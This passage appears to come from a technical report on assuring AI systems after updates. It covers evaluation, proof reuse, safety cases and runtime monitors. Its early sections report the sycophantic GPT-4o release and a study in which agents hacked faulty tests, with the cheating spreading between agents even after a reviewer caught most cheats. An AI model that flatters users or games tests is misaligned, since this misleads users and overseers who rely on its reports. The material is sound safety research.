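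OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a new version of its model. Tests of general behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were good. The company later called this the wrong decision.

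OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. In the assurance chain, the specification was sound on this point, but nobody had checked the new model against it.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The R-BED scheme for tracking evidence leaves out combined effects of this kind, and testing each change separately would not have found this one.

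OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behavioural problems could block a release even when other measurements looked good. It also planned early trials with volunteers for some releases and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI didn't publish figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become, so outsiders cannot tell how large a change the tests had missed. The case is still the clearest evidence here from a system in real use, and it shows the value of keeping the old version ready to restore.

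### Change without any update

An agent's behaviour can also drift because of what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. The models' parameters never changed, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told the agent to report a task it could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

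Most of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" there, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. To test whether the cheat itself caused this, Vaid also planted files that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Adding one accepted cheat to a file with none raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra.

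Detecting cheating did not reliably prevent more of it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent were cheating after three more rounds, versus 30 per cent when they stayed silent.

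Other results in the same study are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Whether agents keep cheating also seems to depend on what they can still see. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

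Vaid used only programming problems with one faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so nobody knows how often such a chain would start in a working team. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. It adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board influenced them. Even so, a test of one agent working alone is poor evidence of how that agent will behave in a team.

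### Setting up a before-and-after comparison

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital a new version of the language model that takes nurses' orders for the delivery robot. The hospital should keep a frozen copy of the old version and run the two side by side, with the same standing instructions, tools and settings, and the same judge grading the answers. Old scores are a poor substitute because the judge is often a language model too and may have changed since it gave them. If agents choose their own updates, their criterion for choosing may also drift, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns, so the assessor needs a fixed one.

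If the system learns, the assessor should test a copy with learning switched off, as Das and colleagues did. Otherwise the copy may learn from the test. Such a system needs more than one comparison, because the simulated refund agent went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds.

The assessor should give both versions the same tasks and compare the results task by task. In the full set of tests that Das and colleagues tried, the learning agent failed 514 that its frozen copy passed, and the frozen copy failed 242 that the learning agent passed. The failure totals differ by only 272, although the two versions had different results on 756 tests. A hospital would want to read each new failure, because a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy reply.

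Old tasks find only the faults that someone has already thought to test for, as the GPT-4o update showed. The assessor should add tasks aimed at the change: questions that resemble the new training data, tasks where the agent can see its own notes, and tasks where it can see other agents' graded work. People should also use the new version freely for a while and report anything that feels wrong. The assessor must run each new task on the old version too, since a fault that appears in both versions is not drift.

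Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so each task needs several test runs on each version, and detecting rarer failures takes more. Repeated test runs are enough for a model the supplier has already trained. A hospital that wants to know whether its own fine-tuning method is safe also has to repeat the training with different seeds, because a single training run could turn out well by chance and hide the nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found.

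Comparing a system with a frozen version shows that its behaviour has changed, but may not show why. To find out why, the assessor needs another control that differs only in the suspected cause. Schreiber and Goldstein used secure code, and Zhao and colleagues used extra instructions of equal length. For an agent with a memory, the simplest control is the same agent without it. When *MemEvoBench* (2026) removed the memory, unsafe answers fell sharply.

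The assessor also has to decide what to count. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety benchmark and judge, and recommends also measuring how well the model does its job. A model that can no longer answer coherently may look safer than it is. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. The hospital should therefore report wrong rooms, missed deadlines and unsafe orders separately, and should fix the questions and the acceptable rates before anyone sees the new version's answers.

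## Carrying proofs and safety cases over to a changed controller

Running the old and new versions of a controller on the same tasks shows how they differ on those tasks. A proof covers every input in a stated region, so it is worth keeping after an update if possible. Whether the old proof still holds depends on how much safety margin it left and how far the update can change the controller's output.

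### Room to spare

Suppose a small neural network decides how hard a delivery robot brakes. Engineers give each decision a safety score, where zero or more is safe, and prove that the score is at least 0.30 for every speed and distance in a certain region. The manufacturer then retrains the network, and an engineer proves that the score has changed by at most 0.12 anywhere in that region. For every input,

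new score ≥ old score − 0.12 ≥ 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

The proof still holds, with 0.18 to spare.

If the score could change by as much as 0.35, the same calculation gives −0.05. This result does not show whether the new controller is safe or dangerous, because the largest change may occur where the old score was 0.90, or it may make the robot safer.

Each update reduces the margin. After three updates of up to 0.12 each, the guaranteed score falls from 0.30 to 0.18, then 0.06, then −0.06. A team that measures each change from the previous version but checks it against the original 0.30 would wrongly approve all three. It should subtract each change from the remaining margin, or compare the newest version directly with the one it proved safe. The direct comparison may leave a larger margin, because a later update can undo part of an earlier one.

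The same reasoning works when the surroundings change and the controller does not. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives an example with two inputs, each between 1 and 2, and a proof that the output stays between 1 and 8. Any output from −10 to 10 is safe. The range of each input then widens by 0.01 at each end, so every new input pair lies within 0.02 of an old one. If the output can change at most 100 times as fast as the input, it moves by at most 2 and stays between −1 and 10, just inside the safe range.

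These arguments need a proved bound on how much the controller's output changed. Testing a thousand inputs gives only the largest difference among those thousand. Comparing the output ranges of the two networks can give a loose bound. If both produce values between 1 and 8, the ranges alone allow a difference of 7, even when the networks are identical.

Differential verification bounds how much two networks' outputs can differ on the same input. The difference starts at zero, and the method calculates layer by layer how large the changed weights (the numbers a network learns in training) can make it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this. Its median speed-up was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools. In the worst case, however, proving such a bound is as hard as verifying a network from scratch.

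The method also works poorly for networks that assign inputs to categories, such as a road-sign reader. When the two highest scores are almost equal, a tiny change can switch the category. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences did not help prove that two networks always give the same category, and they argue that no refinement of the method would fix this. They proposed a weaker requirement that takes the network's confidence into account, and their tool proved it in more than four times as many cases as a leading general verifier.

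For one common kind of update there is a simple formula. Engineers often adapt a network by changing only the weights in its last layer. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that the old proof carries over if the total size of the weight change is at most

m / (c × η).

Here m is the margin, η is the largest total size of the signals that can reach the last layer, and c is the size of the coefficients in the safety property. Each size is the square root of a sum of squares. With a margin of 0.30, a c of 1 and signals of size up to 10, the weights may change by 0.03 in total.

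### Small changes in a feedback loop

So far the margin covers a single decision, but a controller makes many, and each one affects the situation in which it makes the next. If the new version steers slightly further left, the robot will be further left when its camera takes the next picture.

Let e be the gap between where the robot is under the new controller and where it would have been under the old one. In each step, the gap can grow for two reasons. The two robots start the step in different places, and the step multiplies that difference by at most L. The new controller may also act differently from the old one in the same place, which adds at most δ. So

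next gap ≤ L × e + δ.

Both robots start in the same place, so the gap is at most δ after one step and δ(1 + L) after two. After T steps it is at most

δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = δ(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

as long as L is not exactly 1. With L = 1.1, δ = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is about 11.6, more than a thousand times the change in a single step. A margin of 0.30 in the same units covers only the first 14 steps.

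The result depends heavily on L. If L is 1, the gap after 50 steps is at most 0.5. If L is 0.9, each step shrinks earlier errors and the gap never exceeds 0.1, however long the robot runs. Knowing that an update is small is therefore not enough to tell whether it is harmless.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction, and real errors often partly cancel. But it assumes that δ holds wherever the new controller takes the robot, so it no longer applies once the robot leaves the region in which the engineers compared the two controllers.

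A proof based on an invariant avoids the problem. The stopping car is safe as long as every decision leaves it enough distance to brake. To carry that proof over, an engineer checks that the new controller preserves this invariant from every state in which it holds, however far the car is from the path the old controller would have taken. Designers who expect to update a controller therefore have a good reason to prefer such proofs.

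### Rechecking a neural network

If the margin is too small, engineers have to verify the new network, but they can use the old proof as a guide, an approach called incremental verification. Most of the research concerns networks whose neurons each output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A verifier calculates the possible outputs for a range of inputs at once. The result is imprecise when a neuron is on for some of these inputs and off for others. If the range of outputs is too wide to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off, and tries again. The splits form a tree, and the cases at the ends of the branches together cover every input.

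Ugare and colleagues built a tool, IVAN, that stores this tree. Given a new network with the same layout, IVAN starts from the final cases and recalculates each with the new weights. If a case fails, IVAN splits it further until it proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. IVAN also removes splits that helped little the first time. In a small worked example, verification takes nine calculations from scratch, five with the stored tree and three with the trimmed tree.

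IVAN's new proof is as sound as one built from scratch, even if the two networks behave differently, because the final cases cover every input whatever the weights are. An unsuitable tree only makes verification slower.

The main tests used networks of 300 to 9,508 neurons, with weights rounded to save memory and computing time. The average speed-up was 2.4 times on networks that classify small images and 3.8 times on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a speed-up of 43 times.

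Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random, by 2, 5 or 10 per cent. The table shows the average speed-up over starting from scratch. A figure below 1 means reuse was slower.

| Network | Neurons | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple | 512 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Small photographs, standard | 4,852 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
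| Small photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Small photographs, deep | 6,756 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues say that even the 2 per cent change altered the networks more than ordinary rounding or fine-tuning does. Still, the old tree clearly becomes less useful as the networks become more different.

A later tool, described in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, improves the order of the checks by starting with the old cases most likely to contain a counterexample. On 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, it clearly outperformed IVAN when the new network broke the property and did about as well when the network met it. An assessor who suspects that an update is faulty would benefit most, because a single counterexample proves that the network breaks the property.

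Other methods reuse parts of a proof for further questions about the same network. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied stored ranges of values at a middle layer. If the values for a new question fall inside a range already proved safe, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. On one large set of questions, this made verification up to 1.91 times as fast for some networks and up to 14 per cent slower for others. To avoid the slowdowns, they try 200 sample questions first and switch reuse off if it seems unlikely to save time.

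Proving properties from scratch has become faster too. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to 25 times on handwritten digits and 80 times on small photographs. An old speed-up figure for reuse may therefore be of little help in judging whether reuse is worthwhile today.

### Repairing one layer

For each layer, Cheng and Yan store a range that contains every value the layer can produce, which is simpler than storing a tree. After an update, they check that each new layer maps the previous layer's old range into its own old range. If every layer passes, the proof carries over. The checks are independent, so they can run at the same time.

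If one layer fails, the engineer calculates a wider range for it and follows it through the later layers. Once the values fall back inside an old range, the repair is complete. If they never do, the engineer must check whether the network can actually reach the extra values. In the worst case, the first layer fails and nothing can be reused.

A failed check may mean only that the calculation was too rough. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the old proof requires a neuron to stay at or below 12. After the inputs widen, a quick estimate gives a maximum of 12.4, which is over the limit. An exact calculation for the first two layers gives 6.2, so the proof still holds.

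The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that followed a track using a camera. Whenever an image produced values outside the verified range, they recorded the wider range and verified the network again. This took 0.2 to 5.3 per cent of the original verification time. Rechecking fine-tuned networks took 4 to 38 per cent, counting only the slowest of the checks that could run in parallel.

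Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after those that process the camera image, because the verification tools of the time could not handle the whole network. They left the image-processing layers unchanged during fine-tuning, so that every version of the verified layers took inputs from the same range. Such a proof shows that the vehicle picks an acceptable steering point whenever those inputs lie in the verified range, but not that the image-processing layers have recognised the track.

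The image classifiers in the other studies have a similar limit. Engineers prove that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture don't change its label, which is much weaker than proving that a car will stop. Language models are also far larger than any of these networks, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer. For now, proof reuse is practical for small networks with precise safety properties, such as those for avoiding aircraft collisions.

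### Which parts of a safety case survive retraining

Most of the evidence in a safety case is something other than proof, such as test results, descriptions of training data and assumptions about where people will use the system. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) ask how much of this evidence a developer can keep after retraining a learned component. The usual practice is to repeat the entire assessment, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model.

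Transfer assurance is based on transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a network fixed and retrain the rest. Parts of the safety case likewise stay fixed. The process has three stages.

In the first stage, the developer builds the safety case, identifies any assumptions that could stop being true, and sets up a monitor for each. For example, if a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, a monitor should detect other voices. A second source of information can sometimes reveal an error. If a car's camera detects a 30 mph sign but satellite positioning places the car on a British motorway, the car has probably misread something.

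The second stage begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to change the model. People who understand the safety case work out which claims the change affects and write down their reasons. Picardi and colleagues do not expect to automate this step, called change-impact analysis. Retraining isn't always necessary, since the operator may be able to keep the system away from the conditions that caused the alarm.

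In the third stage, the developer retrains the model and redoes the affected parts of the safety case. For example, if an object detector has to learn a new type of vehicle, the developer must justify the new images and their labels but may not need to justify the old images again. The new evidence may rest on new assumptions, which need their own monitors.

Picardi and colleagues recommend planning the retraining and the assurance together, so that the developer chooses a form of retraining that preserves evidence. Cheng and Yan did something like this when they kept the image-processing layers fixed. The output can still change, though, because it also depends on the retrained layers. Records of where the old data came from can remain valid after retraining, but test scores for the complete model can't, unless someone has a bound on the change. Harmful answers have increased after fine-tuning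 on harmless data, so it would be risky to assume that the old scores still apply.

Transfer assurance is still a proposal, which Picardi and colleagues illustrate with examples but have not carried out on a system. They acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring part of a model that learns in stages, and no guidance on when to collect new data, relabel old data or restrict the system's use.

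### Safety cases connected to live data

A safety case on paper does not update when its evidence changes. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), by engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a tool called AdvoCATE that lets a piece of evidence depend on a measurement from the running system. The tool shows each claim in green, orange or red, depending on how well the current data support it.

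One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the distance from the centreline using a camera on the wing. The network was trained on images from clear and overcast weather, and shadows or a missing stretch of centreline can cause errors. If a monitor detects an image unlike the training data, the evidence that relies on the network loses its green status, and so do the claims that evidence supports.

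Under the strict rule for passing colours upwards, a claim turns red if any of its supporting claims is red. Under the permissive rule, one green supporting claim is enough to keep the claim from turning red, which seems wrong when all the supporting claims have to be true.

Denney and colleagues also revise risk estimates as data arrive. Suppose the safety case assumes that a fault occurs on 2 flights in 1,000. Their rule then allows one fault in the next 500 flights. If four occur, the new estimate is (2 + 4)/(1,000 + 500), or 4 in 1,000. Engineers then recalculate the risk of an accident and stop operations if it exceeds the target. The rule can give false alarms when faults are rare. Even if the true rate is still 2 in 1,000, two or more faults will occur in about a quarter of 500-flight periods.

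AdvoCATE already handles examples of taxiing and landing, using measurements from simulations. Denney and colleagues list as future work a process for changing the system and its safety case in response to observations. Before releasing an update, engineers also need to know which claims it might affect, but live data can show that it has weakened a claim only once the aircraft is using the update.

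Carrying proofs and safety cases over to a changed controller requires a record of which claims depend on which components. Britto proposes that every software change should automatically mark the affected claims, proofs and tests, and reduce what an AI agent may do when the evidence for its work becomes invalid. He calls his design a hypothesis and suggests testing it by making different changes to one system and counting, among other things, how often the design gives false assurance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for model updates that links claims to live measurements, and a case study of a government system for evaluating tenders. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a framework for the US Department of Defense, makes any declaration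 of assurance depend on continued checks, at regular intervals or after particular events.

A US Navy team built a working prototype of part of the cycle, described in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023). The prototype is an image classifier that monitors its own confidence, retrains on new images and replaces its old weights. A replacement must meet the performance standards, and a person must approve it unless the operator has switched that requirement off. In tests on handwritten digits that gradually rotated, retraining helped when the images changed slowly but made little difference when they changed quickly. In use, the prototype has no correct answers to check its own against, so it uses its confidence as a proxy for accuracy. The team left the part that would certify future behaviour for later work.

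### Reusing, repairing or rebuilding the evidence

An engineer can reuse evidence when it depends on nothing that has changed, or when a proved bound on the change fits within the remaining margin. For a controller in a feedback loop, the bound must cover the whole period of operation, unless the proof relies on an invariant. If tests show only that the new controller resembles the old one, the engineer has a reason to look for a bound but cannot yet reuse the proof.

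Repairing a proof or safety case makes sense when the problem is limited to something the engineer can identify, such as one layer whose values leave their old range or one claim about a new type of vehicle. Repair may also mean narrowing the claim. If the robot's proof fails only at high speed, the hospital can lower the speed limit and keep the rest of the proof, provided a separate mechanism enforces the limit.

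Rebuilding is the safer choice when the network has a new layout, when the safety property has changed, or when nobody recorded what the old evidence depended on. It can also be faster, as it was with the 10 per cent weight changes. For small networks, an engineer who cannot tell which will be faster can start an incremental proof and a fresh one together and stop when either finishes, because both are sound.

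A customer who rents a model from a supplier has fewer options. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the customer cannot freeze the version it assessed. Without access to the weights, the customer cannot calculate a bound on the change or recheck a proof layer by layer. It can keep its evidence about separate safeguards, but it has to test the model's behaviour again, perhaps starting with the parts most likely to have changed.

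## Enforcing safety limits whatever the controller does

Engineers who build physical machines can avoid much of the work of rechecking proofs after every update by leaving the complicated controller unproved and placing a small, verified program between it and the motors. This program overrides the controller when the machine is close to a safety limit. The approach, called runtime assurance, works for harms that someone can define in advance and that the machine can detect early enough to prevent.

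### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first developed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems were running. It has four parts:

1. The main controller does the work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
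2. The fallback controller is simple and verified. It only has to keep the machine safe, for example by stopping it.
3. The monitor reads the sensors and calculates whether the fallback could still rescue the machine.
4. The switching rule fixes when the fallback takes over and when the main controller gets control back.

The design depends on knowing the recoverable states, those from which the fallback is certain to succeed. The main controller can do anything while the machine is well inside this set, but the fallback has to take over when the machine nears the edge.

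Nesti and colleagues built such a system for a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. They calculated a set of states from which the fallback, a conventional controller, can restore balance, and gave each state a number that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the set. The fallback takes over when the number reaches 1, and the neural network gets control back only when it falls to 0.1, so that the two don't alternate rapidly. In one test, the network drove the pendulum towards a fall after a hard push, and the fallback recovered it.

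Calculating the number took less than half a microsecond. The network took up to 3.98 milliseconds to produce an output, and the system needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. The monitor therefore also switches to the fallback when the network's output is late.

### The switching rule for a car

For a car driving towards an obstacle, the fallback is full braking. A state is recoverable if it satisfies the simple stopping rule, that the distance left is at least v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the guaranteed braking deceleration. Because the monitor checks only once every ε seconds, the switching rule has to be the longer condition for a controller that takes readings only at intervals.

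That condition allows for one more period at A, the most the engine can deliver. In that period the car travels εv + Aε²/2, and its speed rises to v + Aε. Full braking from the new speed takes (v + Aε)²/(2b). The car therefore needs a distance of

εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b).

Multiplying out the square gives v²/(2b) + Aεv/b + A²ε²/(2b). Collecting the terms gives the switching rule:

distance left ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

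Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2, and is checked every tenth of a second. Accelerating for one period, it travels 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second. It then needs another 40.8 metres to stop, making 42.8 metres in total. The main controller can therefore drive more than 11 metres closer before the brakes come on than it could with a check every half second.

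The invariant argument for the simple stopping rule works here too. If a car passes the check, it will still have room to stop after one more period at full acceleration. Otherwise, it brakes while it still has room to stop.

The proof uses no facts about the main controller. The limit A depends on the engine, b on the brakes and ε on the monitor. The manufacturer can retrain the network, the owner can fine-tune it, or someone can replace it with a program that picks accelerations at random. The car may then no longer be useful for transport, but it will not hit the obstacle. A heavier load, a stronger engine or a slower monitor would change the numbers, so an engineer would have to recalculate the rule.

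The main controller must also be unable to tamper with the monitor or slow it down. Nesti and colleagues ran the two in separate virtual machines on one computer, each with a fixed share of memory and processing time. Only the monitor's virtual machine could send commands to the motors.

### When the model of the surroundings is wrong

A real vehicle does not move exactly as its equations predict, and Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how much this matters. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of the path it follows along a pavement. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicts where the main controller's next command would take the robot. If no fallback is certain to bring the robot back from there within the limit, a fallback takes over immediately. The fallbacks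 are versions of a conventional path-following program. Calculating in advance the states from which one version can recover took about 100 minutes.

The researchers reversed the main controller's steering to cause failures. In 4,000 runs simulated with the proof's equations, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot, looking one period ahead was not nearly enough. The table totals the results on circular paths for three fallbacks and three curvatures.

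| How far ahead the monitor looks | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Looking further ahead compensates for such omissions, but Jäger and colleagues found the right distance by experiment, so the proof alone is no longer enough to show that the finished design is safe. Seventy interventions without a violation are encouraging, though that result could still occur by luck if the true failure rate were 4 per cent.

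All three violations at half a second happened when the real robot could choose between two fallbacks, one that works from further out and one that recovers faster. The violations followed a switch straight to the faster one. In the idealised simulation, having both fallbacks let the main controller keep control slightly further from the path and cut the average recovery time to 2.5 seconds, from 2.8 with the wider-ranging fallback alone. But a second fallback also adds transitions that need checking.

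Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained on recordings of a person steering, drive the robot around an urban test track. The monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. Apart from false starts at the two ends of the route, the fallback took over about once in each of three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. In the earlier tests on circles, the monitor's calculation had taken 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

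### Filtering single actions

When the stopping car fails its check, the fallback replaces the main controller. A shield, or safety filter, instead examines each command and changes only the unsafe ones, by as little as possible.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with 42 metres left. The switching rule requires 42.8 metres because the main controller might accelerate, so it applies full braking. A filter can instead use the actual command and, if that is to accelerate, reduce the acceleration to zero. Holding the speed for a tenth of a second uses 2 metres and leaves exactly the 40 metres the car needs to stop, so full braking can wait one more period. The guarantee still doesn't depend on the main controller, because the filter checks every command, whatever produced it.

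For this car, the filter needs one short calculation. Jäger and colleagues point out that for machines with more complicated motion, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every period and may not finish in time. It can also reach a state in which no permitted action is left, unless its rule accounts for motion far enough ahead, as a rule based on stopping distance does. Near the limit, small changes can turn the filter on and off many times a second, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

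Some engineers try to smooth the handover by mixing the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. This makes safety harder to prove, because two safe commands can average to an unsafe one. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle into the post.

### Faulty sensing and needless stops

A correct switching rule is no help if the monitor misses an obstacle. If the monitor relies on the same neural network as the main controller, both will miss any obstacle the network misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the monitor its own detector, a conventional program that analyses the geometry of laser-scanner data. The program is certain to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. A low obstacle is certain to be detected only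 when the car is close, which limits how fast the car can go and still be sure of stopping.

The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

In a driving simulator, Bansal and colleagues made the network overlook a parked obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. The car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and never crashed with one. However, the car with the monitor never finished the route, because each run ended once it stopped.

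Needless stops were the larger problem when the obstacle stood in the next lane. The neural network alone finished all ten runs, in 10.5 seconds on average. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, could not determine which lane the obstacle was in, and the car finished only one run out of ten. The new design takes the lane positions from the neural network and merely eases off the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane. With this design, the car finished seven runs out of ten, in 15.1 seconds on average.

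A test in a second simulator used obstacles in the car's own lane. The monitor passed the position of the missed obstacle to the planner, which could change lanes before the brakes came on. The car finished 29 of 39 runs.

Using the network's lane positions makes the new design riskier than the old one when lane detection fails and the network also misses an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and they prove that the monitor still protects against a missed obstacle as long as lane detection works. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9 if the monitor doesn't intervene, and a lane fault misleads the monitor half the time. By their formulas, the probability of an accident when both faults occur is 0.20 with the old design, 0.56 with the new one and 0.92 with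 no monitor.

The monitor now depends on an output of the main controller, so anyone who updates the network after release has to show again that its lane detection works. In the main simulation, one network produced both the lane positions and the obstacle detections, so a single bad update could damage both.

The same kind of dependence appeared in a second experiment by Nesti and colleagues, with a small rover in a corridor. The monitor lowers the speed limit in two steps as the rover nears an obstacle, then stops the rover. The researchers set the distances for these steps by trial, because the wheels slid on the floor, and tested the front distances at the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.

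They chose shorter distances at the sides because the corridor was only two metres wide and longer ones would have stopped the rover constantly. They considered this safe because the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second. A new network with a higher speed limit would remove that justification. In one test, a simulated attacker doubled the commanded speed, and the rover completed the course with the monitor slowing it several times. However, one run is little evidence that the side distances are sufficient.

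*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for faulty sensing. A perception component should report "unknown" when the conditions it relies on no longer hold, instead of presenting a guess as fact. A monitor could then slow the car, though this would cause more needless braking.

None of these tests involved an aircraft or a full-size road car. The tests show that the method works in simulators and on small machines at low speed, and that a design that is safe in its mathematical model can fail badly on a real wheeled machine.

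### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor that predicts half a second ahead cannot prevent a harm that becomes unavoidable a minute before it happens. If the system plans its actions, the whole plan can instead be checked before the first action. Verified plan checkers already do this for planning problems with a precise goal and model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the idea to powerful AI systems of any design.

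The proposal needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit. The AI system's output has no effect on the world until the verifier approves it. As with Simplex, approval doesn't depend on how the output was produced, so a new version of the AI system needs no new guarantee.

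People are the hardest part of the surroundings to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe in every case. This keeps the model simple, but it can make the system very cautious. For example, a car may never get permission to pass a pedestrian on the pavement if any pedestrian might step out at any moment.

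If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most p in each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. This is a good reason to approve plans for short periods, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. When a period ends, the system needs a new approval or has to move to a safe state. They also want a monitor to detect signs that the world model is wrong.

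A world model that predicts accurately can still be unsafe to use. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that errors can also enter through the observations, the evaluation of plans or the way the machine carries them out, and can persist through updates.

A system also needs a fallback for when the verifier rejects its plan or the monitor raises an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so they require a trustworthy backup. In some situations there is no good backup. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a hospital robot that halts while carrying urgent medicine may harm the patient waiting for it. Even for the stopping car, full braking is dangerous if a lorry is close behind, but the monitor would still brake because the specified forbidden states concern only the obstacle in front.

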